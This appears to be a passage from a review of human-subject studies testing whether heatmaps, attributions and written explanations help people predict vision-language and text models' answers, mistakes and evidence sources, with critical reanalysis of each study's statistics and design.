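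Such cases are common enough to matter. In the dermatology cases, the interaction between image and description made up 28.4% to 38.3% of the total attribution, depending on the description's length. Javadov and colleagues also asked models which answer each input alone would have supported, then classified these reports by the same rule they used for the models' actual behaviour. A study can compare readers' answers with both the reports and the behaviour only if readers can also answer "either".

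With one text and one image, the options would be text, image, either, both and neither. "Neither" is for answers that the model also gives when both are covered, because it knows them from training. Chance accuracy is 20% if all five are equally common. With four blocks, a full list of single blocks and pairs gets long, so it's easier to let readers tick every block they think the model used and, if they tick more than one, ask whether one would have been enough.

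An ordinary attribution can look the same whether the model needed two parts of the input together or could have used either one alone, so a study should also report accuracy with the answers "both" and "either" merged. If merging them raises accuracy a lot, readers noticed that two parts mattered but couldn't tell whether the model needed both.

### Counting errors by modality

An overall accuracy can also hide a tendency to name one modality. The numbers in this table are invented. Readers could answer text, image or both, and the last column is for a separate group that saw the same 200 trials without the attribution. ("Either" is left out to keep the table small.)

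| The model used | Trials | Readers said text | Readers said image | Readers said both | Correct | Correct without attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| Image | 80 | 4 | 72 | 4 | 90% | 60% |
| Both | 40 | 2 | 26 | 12 | 30% | 50% |
| All trials | 200 | 38 | 138 | 24 | 58% | 58% |

The readers answered correctly in 58% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. But they named the image in 69% of trials, although the model used only the image in 40%. When the model used only the text, they answered "image" half the time. Given an X-ray and a referral letter, for example, they would often believe that the model had used the X-ray when it had used only the letter.

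The attribution raised accuracy by 30 points when the model used the image and lowered it by 20 points in the other two cases, although the overall explanation gain is zero. Readers without the attribution did equally well on text and image, so the display itself seems to have pushed people towards the image. An experimenter who saw only the bottom row would miss this and might drop a method that a different colour scale could have fixed.

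These readers were right 84% of the time when they answered "text" (32 of 38), but only 52% of the time when they answered "image" (72 of 138). Someone using such a display could therefore trust a "text" answer much more than an "image" answer.

When each modality has several blocks, a second table should separate choosing the wrong block within the right modality from choosing the wrong modality. If the model used the plaque, a reader who names the map has made the first error, and a reader who names a paragraph has made the second. These breakdowns need more data than a single accuracy does. With 80 answers, the 40% in the first row has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 11 points, even if the answers are independent.

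*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains a real table of this type, although its participants labelled models' answers rather than reading attributions. To check whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace human labellers, the study gave both the same 100 answers and asked whether each came from the image, the caption or neither. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people on all 50 answers they had assigned to the image and on 36 of the 37 they had assigned to the caption. But it gave a source to many of the 13 answers that people had labelled "neither", a disagreement that the high overall agreement would have hidden.

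### Guessing a hidden prompt from a heatmap

Bilgiç and colleagues studied a problem with heatmaps for CLIP and similar models. If the software asks for a heatmap for "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog, the map often highlights one of the animals that is there. They trace this to the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for prompts, which are similar for related words. With every list scaled to length 1, the list for "sheep" can be split into two parts:

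sheep = cos θ × dog + remainder

Here cos θ is the similarity between the two words, and the remainder has nothing in common with "dog". Many heatmap methods are at least roughly linear in these numbers, so the heatmaps split in the same way:

map for "sheep" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the remainder

At a similarity of 0.6, the sheep map contains 60% of the dog map. Across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard image collection, the average similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10.

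Orthogonal semantic projection (OSP) subtracts whatever the prompt shares with a list of other concepts and calculates the heatmap from the remainder. It leaves the model unchanged and works with existing heatmap methods.

The user study used 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects. Five methods, each with and without OSP, produced heatmaps for three prompts per photograph, for a total of 1,500 heatmaps. Two prompts named objects in the picture and the third named an absent one. The 200 participants, from 21 countries, each judged 30 heatmaps plus an attention check, which 98% passed. Without seeing the prompt, they answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" by choosing one of the two objects or "None of them". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the correct answer and rated how well the heatmap conveyed it.

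Accuracy, confidence and the final rating, which the study calls trust, were all higher with OSP. Bilgiç and colleagues give the scores only in charts, but they report an analysis of variance with F(1, 1950) = 149.8 for the effect of OSP on accuracy and 38.2 for its effect on confidence. The 1,950 degrees of freedom are consistent with 196 participants who each had one average score for each of the ten conditions (1,960 scores minus ten), presumably over three heatmaps each. If so, a rough estimate is that OSP raised accuracy by about 0.55 standard deviations and confidence by about 0.28. If accuracy was between 50% and 70%, and each person's three answers were independent, the accuracy gain was around 15 percentage points. The choice among the five heatmap methods accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy as OSP did.

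The effect on accuracy is probably real and fairly large, but the study's conditions favoured OSP. OSP's list of other concepts contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one. The study used these same objects as prompts, so OSP was separating exactly the candidates that participants had to tell apart. Someone explaining a new photograph wouldn't usually have such a list, though OSP also improved automatic scores with much longer, general lists.

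The instructions may also have helped. The study's tutorial, *Welcome to the Experiment*, told participants that the heatmap for a missing object "might look scattered, random, or highlight irrelevant areas" and that the right answer was then "None of them". OSP is designed to weaken highlights for missing objects, so its heatmaps should fit this rule better. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent objects, as in the invented table, would show how much of the gain came from the rule.

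One clear advantage of this design over a block trial is that the experimenter chooses the prompt, so the correct answer is certain and no removal test is needed. Because the three prompts are used equally often, anyone who guesses without the heatmap will be right a third of the time, whatever they know about horses and dogs.

But guessing the prompt differs from naming the block a model used. Participants here see the evidence marked on a heatmap and have to guess the question, whereas readers in the bridge trial know the question and have to find the evidence. There is also no text attribution, so participants never have to weigh words against pixels. The answer key records only which word the software used, so every participant would still answer "dog" and be marked correct if someone had outlined the dog by hand without running a model.

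High accuracy in this study therefore means that a heatmap clearly points to the object named in the prompt, even if the model's score depended on the grass behind it. Bilgiç and colleagues tested that dependence separately, by removing and restoring pixels in order of their heatmap scores. On this test, where higher is better, OSP barely changed the result for LeGrad (6.60 without it, 6.59 with it) but raised AttentionCAM's from 0.59 to 2.60.

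A modified version could come closer to a block trial. The experimenter would pair each photograph with a prompt that names none of its objects, such as "a day at the farm", cover each object in turn, and keep the photographs where covering one object clearly changes the match score most. Participants would then say which object the score depended on, and a neat outline around the wrong animal would lead them to the wrong answer.

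## Experiments in which people guess a multimodal model's answers and mistakes

Most reader experiments on multimodal models ask people to predict the model's answer, or whether the answer is right, rather than which block the model used. Nearly all of them use models that answer questions about photographs. The models date from 2016 to 2025 and made mistakes that current ones rarely make, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the findings about how people read the explanations may still hold.

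### Learning a model's habits

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well crowd workers could predict the behaviour of a 2016 model nicknamed Vicki, which chose from 1,000 possible answers. When asked for the colour of a small object, Vicki often gave the most prominent colour in the picture, even when the object wasn't there. It also based many answers on just the first few words of the question.

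The study used seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images each. Each of the 280 workers got a single question, practised on 50 images and then took a test on the other 50. Nobody could take part twice, because what they had learned about Vicki would have carried over. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, while others had to pick its exact answer from the list of 1,000. For this harder task the researchers paired questions with random images, so a worker might have to predict what colour Vicki would give for an umbrella when the image didn't contain one.

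Some workers got feedback after every practice image, and the rest got none:

| Workers predicted | Best simple rule | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Vicki was right | 58.29% (always say "right") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| Vicki's exact answer | 31.43% (its most common answer to that question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

On exact answers, workers without feedback did worse than the simple rule because they didn't know which answers Vicki tended to give. For example, its answer to "What time is it?" was usually something like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Workers learned this from feedback, but they must also have learned how its answers changed with the picture, because they ended up almost 20 points above the rule.

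It is less clear what workers learned about Vicki's mistakes. Each worker saw only one question, so part of the 13-point gain may come from learning whether Vicki usually got that question right or wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how well workers would do by always guessing the more common outcome.

### Heatmaps that didn't help

The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second was a pair of attention maps, one over the image and one over the words of the question. The third was Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws a heatmap on the image for Vicki's top answer.

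Workers saw an explanation during both practice and the test with feedback, only during practice with feedback, or only during the test without feedback. Their accuracy did not differ significantly in any of these arrangements from that of workers in the same feedback condition who saw no explanation.

The study could have missed a gain of a few points, but probably not one as large as the gain from feedback. The 280 workers were spread over roughly 20 combinations of task, feedback and explanation, or about 14 each if the split was even. Even if those workers differed only by chance, the 95% interval around a difference between two groups would be about plus or minus 5 points.

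For the confidence bars, there was little to find. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict Vicki's failures, and a network that received the five numbers in the bars reached only 61.43%, barely better than always saying "right". (With the confidences for all 1,000 answers, it reached 81%.)

A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, while one that received the question and image features reached 65%. This difference might mean that the heatmaps contain a clear sign of failure that people overlook.

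These results are hard to interpret, partly because no network received the question alone. The test had only seven questions, so a network could do fairly well just by learning which ones Vicki tends to get right. The network that scored 65% also had the question, which is evidence against this explanation, but thousands of unhelpful image features can also make a network worse. The test was also small. The published percentages fit 350 pairs of a question and an image (seven times 50), so the 8-point difference between the two networks has a margin of error of about 7 points.

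The networks also trained on about 81,000 examples, while people had 50, according to an earlier version of the study, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017). A pattern that takes thousands of examples to learn is of little use to someone reading a heatmap. Workers who had feedback but no heatmap scored 75.75%, slightly more than the network. Someone who could read the heatmaps as well as the network might therefore still gain nothing from them, if the heatmaps only showed what that person could already infer from the picture.

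The 73.14% is evidence that the maps contain some information about failures, but not that people could have seen it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the relative abilities of people and networks. When they tried the task, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, give a more direct reason why heatmaps fail here. Their participants predicted whether a newer model would be right, and scored 57.18% without attention maps and 56.87% with them. To find out why, the researchers compared the maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. Participants were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the places where a person would look.

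The average rank correlation between the model's attention map and human attention was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones, so how closely the two match is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup.

Ray and colleagues propose adding an "error map". A second network learns to predict when the model will fail, and the error map highlights the parts of the image that lead it to predict failure. They report that people's accuracy improved by 30% with helpful attention and error maps. This could help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but an error map explains the second network, not the model that answered the question. Ray and colleagues say they aim for helpfulness, not faithfulness.

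### Showing more of the model

In the *MultiViz* study, people who saw more of the explanation were better at predicting a model's output. The main experiment divided 15 people into five groups and showed each group one version of the explanation. Apparently the same 15 people did all three tasks: predicting LXMERT's answers to questions from VQA 2.0 (a standard set of questions about images), the film genre that another model chose from a poster and plot summary, and a third model's judgement of whether a speaker in a video was positive or negative.

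Each row of the table adds something to the row above:

| What people saw | Questions about images | Film genre | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores within each modality | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| + interactions between modalities | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| + parts of the input that activate the model's internal features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| + other examples that activate the same features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100.0% |
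| + the weight of each feature in the prediction | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% |

Chance was a little over 25% for the questions, most of which had four options, 10% for the ten genres and 50% for sentiment.

Each percentage comes from three people who judged 20 examples each. For the questions about images, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out what each person scored:

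| Version, in the same order | Individual scores |
|---|---|
| Importance scores | 55%, 55%, 55% |
| + interactions | 60%, 65%, 70% |
| + parts that activate features | 55%, 60%, 70% |
| + other examples | 55%, 75%, 85% |
| + weights | 80%, 80%, 85% |

The 10-point rise from the fourth version to the fifth depends on one person in the fourth version's group, who scored 55%. The other two in that group averaged 80%, about the same as the people who saw everything. The differences between successive versions are therefore too uncertain to show which stage helps.

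The overall rise from 55.0% to 81.7% is more convincing, because everyone in the last group beat everyone in the first, but with only three people in each group, this would happen by chance one time in 20. A follow-up with 100 questions gave 80% for the full version, so the original 20 questions probably weren't unusually easy for people who saw everything. For film genres, the overall rise is only 15 points, with an interval of roughly plus or minus 17 points even if all the answers are independent.

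The experiment also had no group that saw no explanations, so nobody can calculate the explanation gain. (A separate *MultiViz* experiment, on sorting a model's errors into types, did include such a group.) A rough substitute is the score people would get if they ignored the explanations and answered the questions correctly. They would match the model whenever it was right, and LXMERT was right 70.3% of the time in Hessel and Lee's tests, so 55% is poor by that standard.

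But that comparison may be unfair to the participants. The study left out yes/no questions, which tend to be easier for models. Its copy of LXMERT also had a bug that swapped the red and blue channels of the images, so the model confused blue with orange. The bug was probably present in this experiment, and if so, people who answered the colour questions correctly would often have predicted the model's answers wrongly. The researchers found the bug by using *MultiViz*, which counts in the tool's favour.

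A more serious concern is that the later stages may leak the model's answer. For these stages, the software picks the five internal features with the largest weights for that answer, then shows other examples that strongly activate them. If it ranks the features by weight alone, as the description suggests, every input with the same answer gets the same five features and the same examples.

Sentiment has only two possible answers, so people would see only two sets of examples and would just have to work out which set meant "positive". This would explain why all three people in the fourth group got all 20 right. Similarly, if a feature's examples all show blue objects, "blue" is a good guess even for someone who hasn't understood how the model handled the image.

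The results from two extra groups fit this account. People who saw the weights and the parts of the input that activated the features scored 51.7% on the questions about images. Those who saw the weights and the other examples scored 71.7%.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

*Multimodal Explanations* did compare its explanations with a no-explanation baseline, and they made people's guesses much more accurate. Its system, PJ-X, answers a question about an image, writes a sentence to justify the answer and highlights part of the image. A second version identifies which of 397 activities a photograph shows. People saw the correct answer but not the system's, and guessed whether the system had been right. It was right half the time.

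| What people saw | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence and heatmap, from a system trained on ordinary image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Sentence only, from a system trained on explanations | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and heatmap, from a system trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The paper doesn't give the number of participants. All eight figures are multiples of half a point, which would fit 200 judgements per condition. If so, the gains of 12.5 and 29 points each have a margin of error of about 9 points, so both are probably real.

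However, PJ-X writes its sentence to support whatever answer it gave. If the correct answer to "Is the water calm?" is "yes" and the sentence mentions waves and foam, a reader can tell, without knowing what the system looked at, that it answered "no". The activity task should be even easier, because a sentence about someone riding down a mountain path nearly names the activity. Even the system trained on ordinary descriptions raised accuracy by 21 points on that task.

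Readers did better with a sentence and a heatmap than with a sentence alone, by 8.5 points on questions and 4 on activities. The heatmaps' contribution is unclear, because the system with a heatmap also produced better sentences, and no group saw the heatmap alone.

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested PJ-X and two similar systems. The researchers ran each system on colour and greyscale versions of the same images, and kept only the questions that system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the colour image and didn't know about the greyscale versions. Half saw only the system's answer. The other half also saw its written explanation, which couldn't give away the answer because they had already seen it. Participants then rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5.

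When systems had received greyscale images, people rated their ability to recognise colours higher with explanations (1.93 to 2.36 on average) than without them (1.69 to 1.84), so the explanations did not expose the missing colour. Ratings of every other ability rose as well, even though all the answers were wrong. Part of the reason is that the systems could guess colours from context. One system justified its answer by saying that the trees were green, although they were grey in the image it received.

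People gave ratings here rather than predictions, so these findings don't contradict the results in *Multimodal Explanations*. But they make it doubtful that readers in that study did well because they understood how PJ-X worked. A sentence that fits the system's answer helps people infer the answer when it is hidden, but mostly makes the system look more competent when the answer is shown.

### Spotting mistakes

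Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, also asked people to predict whether a model would be right. The study had 90 participants in six groups of 15, who completed 10,513 trials in total. One group saw no explanations. The others saw:

- an attention map over the image
- an attention map that they could redraw to see how the answer changed
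- a map that highlighted whole objects
- labelled boxes, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a written explanation
- all of these explanations

After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities.

People with explanations were more accurate overall. When Alipour and colleagues split the trials by whether the model was right, the difference was significant only where the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 where it was right). The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, so the size of the gain is unclear.

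One possible reason is that explanations just made people more suspicious. Someone who says "wrong" more often will catch more mistakes, but will also reject more correct answers. The overall rise in accuracy counts against this possibility, unless the model was wrong more often than it was right.

A difference in pace is harder to dismiss. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and people without explanations averaged 275 trials, while those who saw every explanation averaged 56. If everyone used the full hour, that is about 13 seconds per trial compared with 64. People with explanations also had to rate each one before making their prediction. They may have noticed more of the model's likely mistakes because they spent longer on each picture. A control group that had to look at each picture for as long would help test this.

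The ratings show the same problem that Ray and colleagues found. People who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted more accurately when the model was right and less accurately when it was wrong. An explanation that people find helpful seems to make them expect a correct answer, whether or not the model gives one.

*Believing Without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a model's answers when they can't see the image, as when a blind person asks about a photograph. Participants saw a question, the answer from LLaVA-v1.5 (a small model from 2023) and its written explanation. They could mark the answer correct or incorrect, or say they were unsure. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this.

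On multiple-choice questions, people who made a decision were right 59.1% of the time. They accepted 61% of the wrong answers and rejected only 14% of the right ones. Some of this tendency to accept answers may have been reasonable, since someone who assumes a model is usually right should accept most of its answers.

The main experiment had no group that saw the answer without an explanation, but a follow-up did make this comparison. Participants judged each answer alone, then again with the explanation, and a third time with a score for the explanation's quality. Seven versions of the follow-up used the same kind of multiple-choice questions and differed only in the last step, so their first two steps can be averaged, which covers about 2,090 judgements:

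| | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17% | 12% | 71% |
| Answer and explanation | 46% | 30% | 24% |

The explanations made people much more willing to decide but barely improved their accuracy, which rose from 59% to 61% among those who made a decision. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, because people probably decided on the easier questions first. If each "unsure" counts as a coin flip, accuracy rises from 53% to 58%. However, He and colleagues paid bonuses only for the last step, so participants had little reason to commit to an answer before reading the explanation.

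The quality score helped more. It combines the share of the explanation's claims about the image that GPT-4o could confirm with how well the explanation rules out the other options. In the main experiment, showing people this score raised their accuracy from 59.1% to 70.2% and reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted from 61% to 45%. Accuracy was only 59.9% when they saw a random number instead, so the improvement came from the information in the score.

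For photographs taken by blind people, He and colleagues used only the check against the image. Showing people which claims GPT-4o had confirmed and which it hadn't raised their accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1%.

This is useful for someone who can't see the picture, but the improvement comes from a second model that has processed the picture. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people can judge an answer from the first model's explanation.

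### Why the results differ

The biggest difference between the studies is probably what the explanation could reveal:

| Study | Explanation | Participants per version | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Confidence bars or heatmaps | About 14 | Not significant |
| Ray and colleagues | Attention maps | Unclear | −0.3 points |
| *MultiViz* | Heatmaps, then examples and weights | 3 | No baseline |
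| *Multimodal Explanations* | Sentence and heatmap | Unclear | +12.5 and +29 points |
| Alipour and colleagues | Heatmaps, diagrams and text | 15 | Higher, mainly when the model was wrong |
| He and colleagues, follow-up | Text | About 30 | About +1 point among people who decided |

People scored highest, and explanations helped most clearly, in studies where a sentence or a set of examples could reveal the model's hidden answer. A heatmap rarely reveals it, because it may show that the truck in an image influenced the answer but not which kind of truck the model classified it as.

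In the bridge trial, a heatmap centred on the plaque could show readers which item the model used without showing whether the model misread 1911 as 1917. So the failure of heatmaps to help people predict mistakes isn't strong evidence that people can't use them to find the source of an answer.

Alipour and colleagues found an effect, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't. The variety of questions is a more likely reason than feedback, which both studies gave. Chandrasekaran's workers saw the same question 100 times and could learn the model's habits for it, which left less for an explanation to add. Alipour and colleagues drew on 3,969 different question-image pairs and left out counting and yes/no questions. Habits would have been harder to learn there, so information about the particular image may have helped more. Nobody has tested this directly.

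The results also differ on whether showing more explanations helps. Accuracy in *MultiViz* mostly rose with each addition, whereas people who saw every explanation in Alipour's study did no better than the other groups. In interviews, some of them said there was too much to take in, or that the explanations contradicted each other. Training may account for part of the difference. The *MultiViz* participants all had or were studying for a science or engineering degree and knew some machine learning, and an instructor taught them how to read each display. Alipour's participants got written instructions and two practice trials. But the additions in *MultiViz* may also have leaked the answer, and its groups had three people each, so the pattern could partly be luck.

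Repeating these experiments with current models would be harder, because a reader who always says "right" does well when mistakes are rare. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on the multiple-choice questions that He and colleagues used. An experimenter can include extra mistakes, as He and colleagues did, but then readers see a model that fails much more often than the one they would normally use. The study will count some sensible trust as overconfidence if readers don't know this, and readers who do know will probably be more suspicious than usual.

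## What comparable experiments show for text alone and for images alone

People may struggle with attributions over text and images because there are two modalities, or because attributions are hard to read in general. Experiments with only text or only images can help separate these possibilities, although some of them mostly test whether people can do the task themselves, such as understanding a review or recognising a dog.

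### Learning from explained examples

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, using movie reviews in some conditions and data about people's incomes in others. For the reviews, each student studied 16 extracts with the model's verdicts, positive or negative, and then predicted its verdicts on 16 or 32 new extracts. The student then studied the same 16 extracts with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explanations covered only the studied extracts, so they couldn't reveal the model's verdicts on the new ones. The model was wrong on half of the new extracts, so a student who answered with each extract's true sentiment would score 50%.

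The table combines forward and counterfactual simulation on the reviews, where the no-explanation baseline was 62.67%:

| Explanation | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (scores for single words) | +0.99 | ±9.58 |
| Anchor (a rule saying which words nearly guarantee the verdict) | +1.71 | ±9.43 |
| Prototype (the most similar known example, with word scores) | +3.68 | ±9.67 |
| Decision Boundary (a series of edits that flips the verdict) | −1.93 | ±13.25 |
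| Composite (all four together) | +3.80 | ±11.09 |

None of these gains is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful gain of several points.

When Hase and Bansal pooled reviews and income data and split the results by task instead, Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points (plus or minus 8.55). It made no clear difference on forward simulation (−2.64, plus or minus 9.59). This may be because students could see the explanation of the original input while judging the edited version, but had to rely on memory in the forward task. The result could also be due to chance, since two of the 20 comparisons in the two analyses reached p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce one on average.

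Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people one test example after every two explained ones to try to reduce how much they had to remember. The 173 crowd workers were shown models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% right on this task, compared with almost 90% for the models, so the workers had few useful intuitions about it.

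A worker first guessed the model's verdict on a review, then saw the verdict and had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident. Edits weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay. In training, the software highlighted important words and updated the highlights and the model's confidence as the worker typed. In the test, the highlights were gone. These are the results for BERT, a neural text model:

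| Shown in training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (a gradient method) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

The simpler model gives each word one fixed weight. Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate BERT, and its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of reviews. The cue words were the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

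None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the verdict, and this result is more precise than the one for movie reviews. The 95% interval for LIME's effect runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, which rules out a large gain. But people who had seen the cue words flipped far more verdicts than those who had seen no explanation, though the gain from the word weights alone was not significant at the usual level. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can know that a few words push the model one way without knowing how all the words in a review combine.

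LIME scores the words of one review, while the cue words apply to every review. People therefore carried general knowledge about the model into the test, much like the habits that Chandrasekaran's workers learned from feedback. Explanations of single inputs may be a poor way to teach such knowledge. In the same study, for example, the linear model's highlights showed exactly how it weighted each word. While workers could see them, they flipped 36.7% of verdicts, compared with 8.2% for workers without highlights. In the test, the two groups were almost equal, at 16.0% and 15.0%.

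This is less discouraging for the bridge trial, in which readers can still see the attribution and only have to interpret that one input.

### Guessing the class from a few words

People score much higher when they guess the class from the explanation itself. In *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) showed 30 university students only ten words from each of 50 movie reviews and asked whether the review was positive or negative. The words came from LIME, L2X and the paper's new method, AIM. L2X and AIM both train a network to pick out important words.

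| Method | Reported accuracy | Answers of "neutral / can't decide" | Accuracy if those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | about 68% |

The reported accuracy excludes neutral answers, which favours methods where people answer "neutral" on the hard cases. LIME scores slightly higher than L2X in the reported figures but lower when neutral answers count as wrong (last column). AIM ranks first either way. The last column is approximate because Vo and colleagues averaged accuracy over participants.

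The more serious problem is that Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, and compared the students' answers with the reviews' actual labels, which in these cases match the model's output. A student who reads "worst", "awful" and "boring" and answers "negative" will be right without learning anything about the model. Ten emotional words chosen with a dictionary, without running the model, might do just as well. About 37% of the words LIME chose on this dataset were punctuation or common words such as "the", compared with 8% for AIM, which probably explains much of the difference in neutral answers.

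Only the reviews the model got wrong would test the explanations. If a positive review complains about awful dubbing and the model calls it negative, a good explanation should lead the reader to say "negative". This study would have left out such a review, and its scoring rule would have counted "negative" as an error.

An earlier experiment avoided both problems. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people up to three fragments of a text and asked them to guess its class. The model had misclassified half of the texts, and people scored points for naming the model's class, even when it was wrong. A confident match earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5, while mismatches lost the same amounts. Answering "no preference" scored 0.

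For Amazon product reviews, LIME averaged 0.74 when the model was right and 0.64 when it was wrong, compared with 0.10 and 0.02 for randomly chosen words. LRP, which passes the output back through the network's layers, averaged 0.26 and −0.01 with single words. So people can infer a model's mistaken verdict from a few words if the method picks words that support that verdict. The model was more than 90% confident on these texts, which probably made its verdicts easier to infer.

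But the fragments, like PJ-X's sentences, reveal which class the model predicted. A method that chose persuasive words for that class would score well even if the model had relied on other words.

A baseline also isn't enough if the model is usually right, because people can predict most of its outputs by answering correctly themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) first had people classify texts without explanations, but chose samples on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate.

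### Checking an image model's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's label was right. About half worked with ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of objects and animals, and the rest with dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the model's confidence and some sample images of the labelled class. Most groups also saw either a heatmap or the three training images with that label that the model treated as most similar to the photograph (its "nearest neighbours").

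| Additional display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The heatmap of the most prominent object came from separate software that did not use the classifier. On ImageNet, people did about as well with it as with the two real attribution methods, with no significant differences among the three. They did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with no additional display.

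These accuracies look less impressive because two thirds of the labels were wrong. A third of the images were ordinary photographs that the model had misclassified, and another third were "adversarial", meaning that tiny changes to the pixels had caused the mistake. Always answering "wrong" would therefore score about 67%, more than any group scored on dog breeds. However, people had only five practice questions to learn that most labels were wrong.

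The ranking also depends on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated accuracy for unaltered photographs, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur in the original datasets. Nearest neighbours then came first on dog breeds, at 82.88%. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%, against 84.79% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier also beat confidence alone, so at least part of this gain didn't come from information about the model. That heatmap may just have drawn people's attention to the object they had to check.

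Eleven machine learning researchers did a smaller version of the test. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. With so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance. No researchers did the task without either display.

Nearest neighbours help because people can compare pictures. If the model calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake fairly obvious, though they don't show which part of the original photograph the model used. The study is good evidence that heatmaps give people little help in checking labels, but it doesn't test whether people can read them.

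### Finding the model's answer among heatmaps

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, came closer to testing that. They showed people a photograph with four heatmaps, each for a different possible class, and asked which class the model had predicted. They left out the class names, so knowing about birds was little use and the no-explanation baseline is simply chance, 25%. Each result comes from about 50 people and has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points:

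| Heatmaps | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, bird species | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When people saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird images, they identified the model's answer about half the time, even when that answer was wrong. When asked to pick the correct species for these wrong predictions, they scored 26.4%, about chance. People could therefore learn something about the model's output from the heatmaps, but almost nothing about whether it was correct. This is consistent with the multimodal studies, where heatmaps did not help people spot mistakes.

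The BagNet results are the most relevant to mixed inputs. BagNet calculates a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each and predicts the class with the largest total. If the four heatmaps shown use the same colour scale, a reader who could add up the colours accurately would always be right. People were right between 30% and 50% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

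Readers in the bridge trial also have to add up attributions, and people in this experiment had trouble doing so with a single modality and four pictures of equal size. Comparing ten dark words with 100 faint patches is probably harder, although the totals in a mixed input may be further apart than those of BagNet's four leading classes.

The most recent image study, *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), reports much higher accuracy, but for an easier task. *MorphoSHAP* calculates Shapley values for whole shapes in an image instead of patches. In the user study, 43 people saw a heatmap and a masked copy of the photograph that showed only the most important region. They answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure".

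| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

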